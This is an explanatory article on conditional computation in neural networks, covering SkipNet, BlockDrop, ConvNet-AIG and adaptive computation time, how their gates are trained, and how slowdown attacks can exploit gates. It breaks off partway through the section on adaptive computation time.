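# Conditional computation in neural networks: how SkipNet and adaptive computation time choose what to run, and how their gates can be attacked

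## What is conditional computation, and what does a gate decide?

Conditional computation means choosing, for each input, which part of a neural network to run. Most neural networks are static, meaning they perform the same operations on every input of a given size. A static image classifier does as much work on a photograph of a blank wall as on one of a crowded street. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) credits the idea of conditional computation to work from 2013 onwards and describes its purpose as separating the number of parameters in a model from the amount of computation needed to run it.

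A gate is a rule or small subnetwork that decides whether a piece of computation runs. Because its decision depends on the input, the amount of computation does too, so whoever supplies the input has some influence over how much the network computes.

### Many inputs do not need the whole network

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Deeper networks tend to be more accurate, but the gains from adding layers shrink quickly. *SkipNet* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), which presented an early design that learns which layers to skip, compared networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network of 38 layers classified 92.50% of the test images correctly, and one of 110 layers, nearly three times as deep, classified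 93.60% correctly.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, measured the waste more directly. They attached six extra classifiers at intervals along ordinary image networks and recorded where each test image first received the right label. The full depth was unnecessary for 95% of images on CIFAR-10, 81% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has two hundred. These figures assume that the network always stops at the first correct answer, which no real system can do. A practical rule, stopping when a classifier's highest probability passes a threshold, still cut average computation by more than half on the two CIFAR sets and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, usually without losing accuracy.

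The amount of computation a model can skip depends heavily on the kind of input. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) tested a 28-layer language model that could emit each token (a word or a fragment of one) from layer 14 when it was confident enough. He set the confidence threshold separately for each kind of text, so that 90% of the early tokens were ones the full model might plausibly have produced. With these thresholds, 96% of tokens could exit early on arithmetic word problems, compared with 8% on explanations written in Chinese. However, a plausible token can still be the wrong digit, and three models that each solved sixty arithmetic problems when run in full solved between 10 and 28 of them with early exit.

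### Residual blocks and FLOPs

Removing a layer from an older kind of network ruins it, since every layer expects the output of the one before. Conditional computation of the layer-skipping sort became practical with the residual block, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced to make very deep networks trainable. A residual block is a short group of layers, $F$, with a shortcut around it that carries the input $x$ unchanged. The output is the sum of the two:

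$$y = F(x) + x$$

The block therefore computes a correction to its input. Without $F$, the output is $x$, a list of the same length and similar character, which the next block can still use.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tried this on trained networks. They deleted one block at a time from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks and, for comparison, one layer at a time from VGG, a network without shortcuts. Deleting any single layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that lower the image's resolution had a modest effect. Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. The signal can go through $F$ or around it at each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes from input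 to output. Deleting a block removes half of these routes, whereas deleting any layer of VGG breaks its only route.

This tolerance has limits. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks at random, error rose to around 20%, roughly three times what Wang and colleagues measured for an intact network of that depth. The choice of blocks therefore matters, and a gate is useful only if it chooses better than chance. Training a network with blocks missing also helps it tolerate their removal. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) describes a method that drops blocks at random during training, running 40 of 54 on average, and uses all 54 afterward. This is not conditional computation, because the choice of blocks does not depend on the input.

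Language models have the same structure. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which each block adds two corrections to a running list of numbers: one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a small network applied to each token alone. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without any retraining, except when the first layer was deleted, which was catastrophic. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports the same for two 80-layer models of about 70 billion parameters. Past the start of these models, removing a deeper layer did more damage.

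Predicting which layer can be safely removed is harder than these results suggest. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared methods for choosing which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Removing the layer chosen by one method raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the layer chosen by another, which looked for layers with similar internal representations, raised it by 9.6%. When three layers were removed, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%.

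A network's work on one input is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Counting a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation, He and colleagues report 3.6 billion FLOPs per image for their 34-layer network and 11.3 billion for their 152-layer network. FLOPs are convenient because they do not depend on the machine, but they are a poor guide to running time. In *Dynamic Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe that savings in running time usually lag behind savings in FLOPs, because chips and software libraries work best with networks that do the same thing for every input.

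### Four kinds of gate

Gates differ in what they can leave out.

- A skip gate reads the data arriving at a block and either runs the block or passes the data around it.
- A halting unit outputs a score after each step and stops the computation once the scores add up to a threshold.
- An early exit is a classifier attached partway through the network, whose answer the system returns, without running the later layers, if its confidence is high enough.
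- Expert routing scores several parallel subnetworks inside one layer, called experts, and runs only those with the highest scores.

SkipNet uses skip gates. Halting units come from adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016 for networks that process a sequence step by step. *vSkipper* (2026) contrasts early exit, which removes everything after a certain depth, with layer skipping, which can drop a block in the middle and continue, and expert routing, which makes its choice within a layer. Unlike the other methods, expert routing usually keeps the amount of arithmetic about the same for every input, because most designs run a fixed number of experts for each token. The input changes only which weights are used, but attackers have still found ways to exploit the router.

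For a skip gate on a residual block, Han and colleagues write the rule as

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + g_\ell(x_\ell)\,F_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad g_\ell(x_\ell) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $x_\ell$ is the data entering block $\ell$ and $g_\ell$ is the gate. The gate has to be hard, that is, exactly 0 or 1. A soft gate that multiplied $F_\ell$ by 0.1 would still need the value of $F_\ell$, and nothing would be saved. Hard gates are awkward to train, because a yes-or-no output gives no hint of how to improve it.

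In practice, a gate makes its yes-or-no decision by comparing a continuous number with a cut-off. An early exit might compare its top probability with 0.9, and a skip gate might run the block when its score reaches 0.5. The gate computes this number from the network's intermediate data and doesn't measure the input's actual difficulty. Training has made the number a fair stand-in for difficulty on ordinary inputs.

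### Average cost and worst-case cost

Suppose a network has $L$ blocks and block $\ell$ costs $c_\ell$ to run. For one input $x$ the cost is the sum of $c_\ell$ over the blocks whose gates are open. Averaged over many inputs, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell\, p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is the probability that block $\ell$ runs. The formula holds even when the gates' decisions depend on one another, as they do with early exits, where stopping at one point closes everything after it.

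For example, Kaya and colleagues added six classifiers to a VGG-16 network for Tiny ImageNet, at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the full cost. With perfect stopping, every image runs the first stretch, 76% run the second, 61%, 47%, 41% and 33% run the next four, and 29% run the last tenth of the network. The expected cost is 0.15 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.61 + 0.47 + 0.41 + 0.33) + 0.10 × 0.29, or about 0.57 of the full network, which matches the 43% saving they report.

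Suppose a network has ten equal blocks, each using one unit of compute, and runs five of them on average. Its expected compute is 5 units, half that of the static network. Every input might run exactly five blocks, or five inputs in six might run four blocks while the sixth runs all ten. An operator who looks only at the average cannot tell these patterns apart, though in the second case some requests take two and a half times as long as most.

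The worst case is the most computation that any permitted input can cause. If some input can open every gate, the worst case here is 10, whatever the average. The average depends on the inputs sent during testing, and it changes when people send different ones. The more computation a network normally skips, the more an input can add. If a network normally runs half its blocks, its computation can at most double from the average, and if it normally runs a tenth, its computation can rise tenfold.

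The gates themselves also use computation, whether or not their blocks run. If each of the ten gates uses 0.05 units, the average rises to 5.5 and the maximum to 10.5, which is slightly more than the network would use without gates. The overhead can be much larger. In Kaplan's 28-layer model, computing the confidence of an early token takes about as much computation as five layers, because the model must score its whole vocabulary. Without the early exit, the model does this scoring once, at the end, for a total of about 33 layer-equivalents per token. With the exit, every token needs 14 layers and one scoring, or 19 layer-equivalents, and a token that fails the confidence test needs 19 more. On these figures, arithmetic text uses about 20 per token and Chinese text about 37, so the gate increases the computation for Chinese text even without an attack.

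A real attack may not reach the maximum. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "worst case" for a maximum that has been proved or exhaustively checked, because most attack studies search for demanding inputs without showing that no input is more demanding. It measures an attack's success by the amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by those used on a comparable ordinary input. When the attacker starts from a particular image, the fair comparison is with that image before it was changed. If the attack raises the number of blocks run on an image from four to ten, the amplification is 2.5, whereas comparing with the average of five blocks would give 2.

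### Attackers, perturbations and gradients

Security researchers classify attacks by what they damage. An integrity attack makes the system give a wrong output, an availability attack makes it slow, expensive or unusable, and a confidentiality attack extracts private information. Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns integrity, such as altering a photograph of a panda so that a classifier labels it as something else. A slowdown attack, also called an energy, latency, efficiency or sponge attack, is an attack on availability that makes a model do more work. Gu and colleagues point out that it may leave the prediction unchanged, often by design, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss it. Variable running time also matters for confidentiality, since someone who measures it may learn something about the input.

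Attackers usually use an adversarial perturbation, a small change $\delta$ added to an input $x$ and chosen to change the network's behaviour. The perturbation budget limits its size. A common budget for images caps the change to any one pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may move by at most 8, which people seldom notice. Other budgets cap the total change across the image, or the number of characters altered in a text. Results under different budgets are not directly comparable, and a large slowdown under a loose budget may not carry over to a strict one.

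To find a useful $\delta$, the attacker picks a quantity $J$ to increase. In an integrity attack $J$ is the network's error. For a slowdown it might be the sum of the gates' scores. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, lists for every pixel value how fast $J$ rises as that value rises. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights; the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Where an entry is positive the attacker brightens that value a little, and where it is negative the attacker darkens it:

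$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the budget and the valid range of pixel values. The attacker repeats the step, often tens of times, because the gradient changes each time the image does.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in $J$ because the image has so many values. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $J$ has an average slope of 0.01 per value, moving one value by 8/255 shifts $J$ by about 0.0003. Moving all of them by that amount in the right directions shifts it by nearly 1, as long as the slopes hold. This can work even against a hard gate, whose output stays flat at 0 or 1 until it flips, because the continuous score behind the cut-off still has a gradient that the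 attacker can follow.

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. Most early slowdown attacks assume a white-box attacker, who has those weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Gu and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the exact weights. They also note that a black-box attacker may not need the model's output probabilities, because response time alone can show whether the last change to the input slowed the model.

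## How does SkipNet choose which layers to skip, and how is it trained?

SkipNet is a residual network for classifying images, with a gate before each residual block. The gate computes a probability of running the block and uses it to decide whether to run or skip it. Wang and colleagues published the design in 2017, when image classifiers with a hundred or more layers were an obvious place to look for wasted computation. The gates are small, but training them was difficult because the usual way of training a neural network doesn't work through a yes-or-no decision.

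### The gated block

Let $x_i$ be the data entering block $i$, $B_i(x_i)$ the output of the whole block with its shortcut included, and $g_i$ the gate's decision. SkipNet computes

$$x_{i+1} = g_i\,B_i(x_i) + (1 - g_i)\,x_i, \qquad g_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

When $g_i = 1$, the next block receives $B_i(x_i)$, as in an ordinary residual network. When $g_i = 0$, it receives $x_i$, so the program doesn't need to compute $B_i$. Since a residual block outputs $B_i(x_i) = F_i(x_i) + x_i$, the formula simplifies to $x_i + g_i F_i(x_i)$, the general form of a skip gate.

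The gates act in order, so skipping an early block changes the data that later gates receive and can change their decisions. A network with 54 gated blocks has $2^{54}$ possible patterns of running and skipping, about 18 quadrillion. Nobody can label images with the right pattern in advance, so the network has to discover good patterns during training.

### Three designs for the gate

A gate has to use much less computation than the block it controls. Wang and colleagues tried three designs. The larger feed-forward gate applies two small convolutional layers (layers that slide a filter across the image), averages the result over the image and turns it into a score. This takes about 19% as much computation as a residual block. A smaller version with one convolutional layer takes about 12.5%. The recurrent gate averages each channel of its input over the whole image, compresses these averages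 to ten numbers and feeds them to a small LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It uses no convolutions, and all the blocks share one LSTM, which takes about 0.04% of a block's computation each time it runs.

Every gate runs on every image, so a gate that uses 19% as much computation as its block saves computation only if the network skips that block more than 19% of the time. In the 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, the lighter feed-forward gates together use nearly as much computation as seven blocks, while the recurrent gates together use about a fiftieth as much as one block. On a 38-layer network for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that feed-forward gates raised total computation by 11% after the first stage of training, because the network skipped too little to offset the computation the gates added.

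After training, the recurrent gate usually performed better than the feed-forward gates. On the 110-layer network, it cut computation on CIFAR-10 by 50%, against 41% for feed-forward gates. On the 152-layer network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it cut computation by 86%, against 62%. The recurrent gate itself needs little computation, but this explains only part of the difference, since the lighter feed-forward gates use at most an eighth of the full network's computation. Its memory probably also helps, because it lets each decision take account of earlier ones.

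### Why a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error. Suppose a gate runs its block whenever its probability is at least 0.5, and the probability for some image is 0.62. Raising it to 0.63 doesn't change the loss, because the block still runs and the output is the same. The slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't adjust the gate, even if skipping the block would have been better. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) explain in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that, in general, the derivative of a hard threshold is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold.

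Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training with soft gates and rounding them only when the finished network was in use, but accuracy was much lower. A soft gate multiplies a block's contribution by a fraction, such as 0.62, instead of by 1. At similar computation on CIFAR-10, a 38-layer SkipNet reached 90.8% accuracy with hard gates in training and 66.7% with soft ones. A 74-layer SkipNet reached 92.4% with hard gates and 52.3% with soft ones. They suggest the cause is a mismatch between training and use, since a network trained on fractional mixtures has never had to work with a block entirely missing.

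SkipNet instead keeps the decision to run or skip a layer binary, and it replaces the missing gradient in a different way in each of its two training stages.

### Supervised pre-training with rounded gates

The first stage trains the blocks and gates together on labelled images. If $p_i$ is the gate's probability of running block $i$, the gate's output is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

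in the forward pass, when the network computes its answer. In the backward pass, when the training program works out the gradients, it treats the output as if it had been $p_i$ itself. The network therefore experiences real skipping, while the gate still receives a slope to follow.

Researchers call this a straight-through estimator. Bengio and his co-authors credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version picks the gate's value at random. It then copies the gradient directly to the score that the gate converts into a probability, without multiplying by the slope of the conversion function. SkipNet includes that slope, but Bengio and his co-authors found that leaving it out worked better.

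The gate learns from how the loss changes with $g_i$, which depends on whether adding a little more of the correction $F_i(x_i)$ would bring the output closer to the right label. If it would, training raises the gate's probability. This calculation requires the value of $F_i(x_i)$ even when the gate is closed, so training must still compute the blocks that the network skips in the forward pass.

The estimate is biased, meaning that it can be wrong on average as well as on individual images. It uses the slope of the loss at a gate value of 0 or 1 to predict how the loss would change if the gate switched to the other value, but the loss may not change linearly between the two. Bengio and colleagues show that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of gates but may not when the gradient passes back through several. Researchers still use the method as a starting point for new work.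 *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), which develops gradient estimators with less noise, presents the same approximation and notes the same bias.

### The objective in the second stage

Pre-training includes no reward for saving computation. The second stage adds one and treats skipping as a problem of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the results. The gate now draws its decision at random, running the block with probability $p_i$. For an image $x$ with label $y$, and a sequence of decisions $g = (g_1, \dots, g_N)$, training minimises

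$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_g\left[\,L(x, y, g) - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\right], \qquad R_i = (1 - g_i)\,C_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ is the prediction loss, and $C_i$ is the amount of computation block $i$ requires. Wang and colleagues set every $C_i$ to 1 because the blocks in their networks require about the same amount. The reward $R_i$ is then 1 for a skipped block and 0 for one that runs. The constant $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and computation. In a network of four blocks with $\alpha = 0.8$, skipping one block is worthwhile if it adds no more than 0.2 to the loss.

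For a single image, the average over decisions is a sum over all possible sequences, each weighted by its probability. Write $\ell(g)$ for the quantity in square brackets and $p(g)$ for the probability of the sequence. Both depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla \sum_g p(g)\,\ell(g) = \sum_g p(g)\,\nabla \ell(g) + \sum_g \ell(g)\,\nabla p(g)$$

The last sum is awkward because it isn't an average and the training program can't estimate it by sampling. The identity $\nabla p(g) = p(g)\,\nabla \log p(g)$ turns it into one. The probability of a sequence is a product of the individual gates' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over gates, and the gradient becomes

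$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla \log p(g_i \mid x_i)\right], \qquad r_i = -\Big(L - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=i}^{N} R_j\Big)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L]$ is the gradient used in ordinary supervised learning. With the sampled gates held fixed, it adjusts the blocks that ran so that they predict the label better. The reward for skipping does not contribute to this term because the reward is constant once the gates are fixed.

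The other term is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes a sampled decision more likely when $r_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. It requires only the final loss and the number of blocks skipped, not a derivative through the decision. The sum inside $r_i$ starts at block $i$ because a gate can't affect earlier decisions, and leaving out the earlier rewards reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Wang and colleagues call the combination of the two terms hybrid reinforcement learning.

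### The reward for one sequence of gates

For example, in a network with four blocks and $\alpha = 0.8$, the reward for each skipped block is $0.8/4 = 0.2$. If the gates' probabilities of running their blocks are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the network might sample the sequence run, skip, run, skip. If the prediction loss is then 0.3, the objective for this sample is $0.3 - 2 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, where lower is better.

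Each probability usually comes from a raw score passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The derivative of $\log p(g_i)$ with respect to that score is simply $g_i - p_i$, so the REINFORCE term changes the score in proportion to $r_i(g_i - p_i)$:

| Block | Probability of running | Sampled decision | $r_i$ | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | run | −(0.3 − 0.4) = +0.1 | +0.01 |
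| 2 | 0.4 | skip | −(0.3 − 0.4) = +0.1 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | run | −(0.3 − 0.2) = −0.1 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.5 | skip | −(0.3 − 0.2) = −0.1 | +0.05 |

The update for block 4 looks wrong, since it makes the network more likely to run the block even though skipping it brought a reward of 0.2. This happens because $r_4$ includes the whole prediction loss, most of which has nothing to do with block 4.

Other samples correct the error. Suppose that running block 4 would have lowered the loss only from 0.30 to 0.28. In a sample where the block runs, $r_4$ is −0.28 and the change in score is $-0.28 \times 0.5 = -0.14$. The block is equally likely to run or be skipped, so the average change is $(0.05 - 0.14)/2 = -0.045$. This correctly makes skipping more likely, because skipping adds 0.2 to the reward and raises the loss by only 0.02. REINFORCE is unbiased in this sense, but single samples vary widely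 around the average, which slows learning.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss can make the gradient less noisy. Bengio and his co-authors proved in 2013 that any such constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, and they derived the one that gives the least noise. In the example, the two values of $r_4$ average −0.19. Subtracting this average changes them to +0.09 when the block is skipped and −0.09 when it runs, and both samples then change the score by −0.045. In real networks some noise remains, because the loss also varies with the image and with all the other gates.

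### What each stage adds

Wang and colleagues tested the training procedure by removing parts of it, using a 38-layer SkipNet with feed-forward gates on CIFAR-10. Reinforcement learning alone, without the supervised term, gave about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among the ten classes. A reward for the final answer carried too little information to train the network to recognize images. Hybrid training from random weights reached 86–87%. Supervised pre-training followed by hybrid training reached 90–93%, depending on $\alpha$, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary 38-layer network. All three versions of SkipNet were trained for the same total number of steps.

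Pre-training already saved some computation, even though nothing in its objective asks for that. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shallower network is easier to train and that the gates drift toward one. Reinforcement learning then added to the saving on every dataset, as the results for the deepest networks with recurrent gates show:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Its accuracy | Computation saved after pre-training | Computation saved after both stages |
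|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers | 93.6% | 23% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 71.2% | 26% | 37% |
| SVHN | 152 layers | 98.1% | 65% | 86% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 101 layers | 77.4% | 15% | 30% |

In each case Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ so that SkipNet's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the ordinary network's. The two stages together took 30–40% longer than training the ordinary network.

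Much of the 86% saving on SVHN was possible without skipping. An ordinary 38-layer network, with about a quarter as many blocks as the 152-layer one, reached 97.9% accuracy on the same images, only 0.2 points lower. Anyone willing to lose half a point could have saved about three quarters of the computation by using the smaller network. Skipping helped more on CIFAR-10, where SkipNet saved half the computation and lost less accuracy than an ordinary 74-layer network, which saves about a third and loses 0.65 points.

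For the same amount of computation, SkipNet was also far more accurate than networks that dropped blocks at random during both training and use. Wang and colleagues measured all these savings in FLOPs, counting only the multiplications and additions in convolutions, so the figures don't show how much faster the network ran.

### Which images used more layers

Wang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by how many of its 36 blocks a 74-layer SkipNet skipped. The images for which it skipped more than 15 were bright and clear, with high contrast, while those for which it skipped fewer than 8 were dark, blurry and often hard for people to recognise. The network also skipped more blocks for classes it classified accurately, such as trucks, than for harder ones, such as dogs.

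The network also tended to run more blocks when Wang and colleagues enlarged test images from ImageNet and SVHN, and ran fewer when they shrank them. The gates seem to have responded to visual features that correlated with difficulty in the training images, so someone who changes those features can change how much computation the network does without changing the subject of the picture.

A residual network for CIFAR-10 has three groups of blocks, each working at a lower resolution than the one before. SkipNet skipped least in the middle group, and within each group it mostly kept the first and last few blocks.

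### Earlier gates, from 2013 and 2015

Gating began with much smaller pieces than whole layers. In 2013, Bengio and colleagues gated 2,000 individual units in a small network that read handwritten digits, allowing each to be active about 10% of the time. Of the several methods they used to train the gates, the straight-through estimator gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for REINFORCE and 1.60% for the best network whose gates had no randomness. This surprised them because the straight-through estimator was the crudest method they tried. The experiment had only one gated layer, which is where the direction of the estimator's gradient is most reliable.

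In *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015), a separate group led by Emmanuel Bengio gated blocks of units instead of single units, since a computer can skip a contiguous block more easily. They trained the gates with REINFORCE and added three terms to the loss. One pushed each block toward a target rate of use over the whole dataset, another pushed each input toward using the target share of blocks, and a third encouraged the gates to vary between inputs. Without these terms, the network tended to keep its blocks on all the time or to stop using some of them early in training.

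On CIFAR-10, the gated network matched an ordinary network's 49.7% error and processed the test set in 2.0 seconds instead of 8.3 on a single processor core. This error is very high by later standards because neither network had convolutions. The speedup depended on specially written code. Without it, the gated network took 10.4 seconds, longer than the ordinary one. The gated network also took 1.5 to 3 times as long to train.

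Emmanuel Bengio later criticised his group's work in *A Retrospective for "Conditional computation in neural networks for faster models"*. He wrote that the group had picked its best results from a random search over settings, when it should have repeated the best runs many times because reinforcement learning results vary so much. He also doubted that reinforcement learning had been the right choice: "We wanted to use it because we are RL researchers." His concern about this variation fits the later SkipNet ablation, in which reinforcement learning worked only when combined with supervised learning.

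### BlockDrop: deciding everything at the start

Three designs for skipping residual blocks, including SkipNet and BlockDrop, appeared in one month of 2017. *BlockDrop* (Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2017) makes all its decisions before the main network starts. It uses a separate policy network, a small residual network that takes the image as input and outputs a probability for each block of a large, already trained network. The policy network used 3–5% as much computation as the large network.

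They trained the policy network with REINFORCE and a reward that depends on whether the answer is right. If the network runs $k$ of its $K$ blocks, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (k/K)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\gamma & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a correct answer is 0.90 if the network runs 17 of its 54 blocks and 0 if it runs all 54. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes errors more, which leads the policy network to keep more blocks. To reduce noise, Wu and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the reward the network would get if every gate took its more likely value.

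Training BlockDrop from a random start failed too. Wu and colleagues first trained only the last block's gate, keeping every other block on, then added the gate before it, and continued backward through the network. They then trained the large network and the policy network jointly, so that the blocks could adapt to others being skipped. On CIFAR-10, joint training raised accuracy from 75.4% with 20 of 54 blocks to 93.6% with 17, compared with 93.2% for the full network. On ImageNet, BlockDrop matched the full network's 76.4% accuracy with 20% less computation.

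To test how much of this came from choosing blocks separately for each image, Wu and colleagues also retrained the network with a fixed set of 17 blocks, spread evenly through the network and the same for every image. It reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.9 points below BlockDrop. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, 69.9% against 73.7%. Much of the saving on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, came from a shorter network being good enough for most images, and a static network can make that saving too.

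BlockDrop also reports the time per image, which the SkipNet work does not. Wu and colleagues built a variant that decides block by block, using scores computed from the previous block's output, much as SkipNet does. On a graphics processor, the full 110-layer network took 24.1 milliseconds per image and BlockDrop took 10.9. The block-by-block variant ran as many blocks as BlockDrop with the same accuracy, but took 29.1 milliseconds, longer than the full network. Wu and colleagues used their own implementation, and faster code might narrow the gap. But a gate that reads the previous block's output must finish before the next block can start, however few FLOPs it needs.

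### ConvNet-AIG: adding noise to get a gradient

The third design from that month, ConvNet-AIG, places a gate at each block like SkipNet but doesn't use reinforcement learning. *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (Veit and Belongie, 2017) instead uses a method for training networks with random discrete choices, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*.

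The method moves the randomness outside the part of the network being trained. If a gate should run its block with probability 0.7, it takes the logarithms of the two probabilities, −0.36 for running and −1.20 for skipping, and adds to each a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The gate then chooses the option with the larger total. With Gumbel noise, it chooses to run the block exactly 70% of the time. For example, if the noise is 0.2 for running and 1.5 for skipping, the totals are −0.16 and 0.30, and the gate skips the block.

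Picking the larger total is still a hard decision with no slope. For the backward pass, Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax, which turns the totals into proportions that add up to 1. The share for running is

$$\tilde g = \frac{e^{s_{\text{run}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{run}}/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{skip}}/\tau}}$$

where $s$ stands for the totals and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. In the example, $\tilde g$ is 0.39 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.01 at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature brings the soft value close to the hard decision, 0, but makes the gradients noisy. A high temperature gives smoother gradients for a decision that the network did not really make. ConvNet-AIG uses the hard decision in the forward pass and the gradient of $\tilde g$ in the backward pass, so it is another straight-through method, with a small bias of its own.

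Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on networks whose units, like gates, are either on or off. In predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, REINFORCE had a loss of 72.0, the plain straight-through estimator 58.9 and the straight-through version of their method 59.3. In generating whole digits, the losses were 112.2, 116.0 and 111.5. The ranking depends on the task, since REINFORCE was clearly worst on the first but close to the other two on the second.

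In ConvNet-AIG the noise has a second purpose. Veit and Belongie found that gates without it quickly settled into always running or always skipping their layer, whatever the image. They also replaced SkipNet's reward with a target rate $t$, adding the penalty

$$\sum_{l=1}^{N} (\bar z_l - t)^2$$

to the loss, where $\bar z_l$ is the fraction of images in the current training batch that ran layer $l$. The penalty concerns the average over images and sets no limit for any single one. Some layers ignored it. Those that lower the resolution, and the last layers of the network, ran for every image because skipping them cost too much accuracy.

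On ImageNet, ConvNet-AIG cut the computation of a 50-layer network by about 20% and a 101-layer network by 33%, with error rates almost identical to those of the ordinary networks. Its gates added 0.04% to the computation. On CIFAR-10, the gated network used 82% of its layers and had an error of 5.8%, compared with 6.6% for the ordinary network. Running all its layers lowered the error further, to 5.1%, so training with gates had improved the network's accuracy, and skipping layers reduced that improvement.

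The network ran the fewest layers on easy photographs with a single, typical view of the object and the most on small or partly hidden objects, but the differences were modest. With a target rate of 0.4, the 50-layer version ran an average of 10.8 of its 16 gated layers, with a standard deviation of 1.1. It ran about one layer fewer on pictures of birds than on pictures of consumer goods.

Veit and Belongie also ran an early test of these gates under attack. They altered bird photographs to make the network misclassify them. Accuracy fell from 75% to 11%, but the layers ran about as often as before. They suggested that the noise in the gates, or the averaging over the whole image, might have protected the gates. However, the attack targeted only the predicted label, and they proposed attacks on the gates themselves as future work.

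## How does adaptive computation time decide when to stop?

Adaptive computation time (ACT) lets a network run the same layers repeatedly on one input, for a number of steps that depends on that input. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) designed it for recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item, but one with ACT can update it several times before reading the next item.

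SkipNet decides which blocks to skip in a fixed stack, whereas ACT decides how many times to repeat one set of layers. ACT blends the results of the steps it has run instead of picking one, so it avoids the random sampling that makes SkipNet's second training stage noisy.

### The halting unit, the threshold and the remainder

After each update, a halting unit reads the new state and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If $s_n$ is the state after step $n$, the score is

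$$h_n = \sigma(W s_n + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and training sets the weights $W$ and the bias $b$. The network adds up the scores and stops at the first step where the total reaches $1 - \epsilon$:

$$N = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{n=1}^{k} h_n \ge 1 - \epsilon\Big\}$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so if $\epsilon$ were 0, every input would need at least two steps. He also capped the number of steps, usually at 100, but his trained networks used far fewer.

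The scores usually add up to more than 1 by the time the network stops. To turn them into proportions, ACT replaces the last score with the remainder, which is whatever the earlier scores left over:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

The state that the network carries forward is then a weighted average of the states it passed through, and it averages its outputs in the same way:

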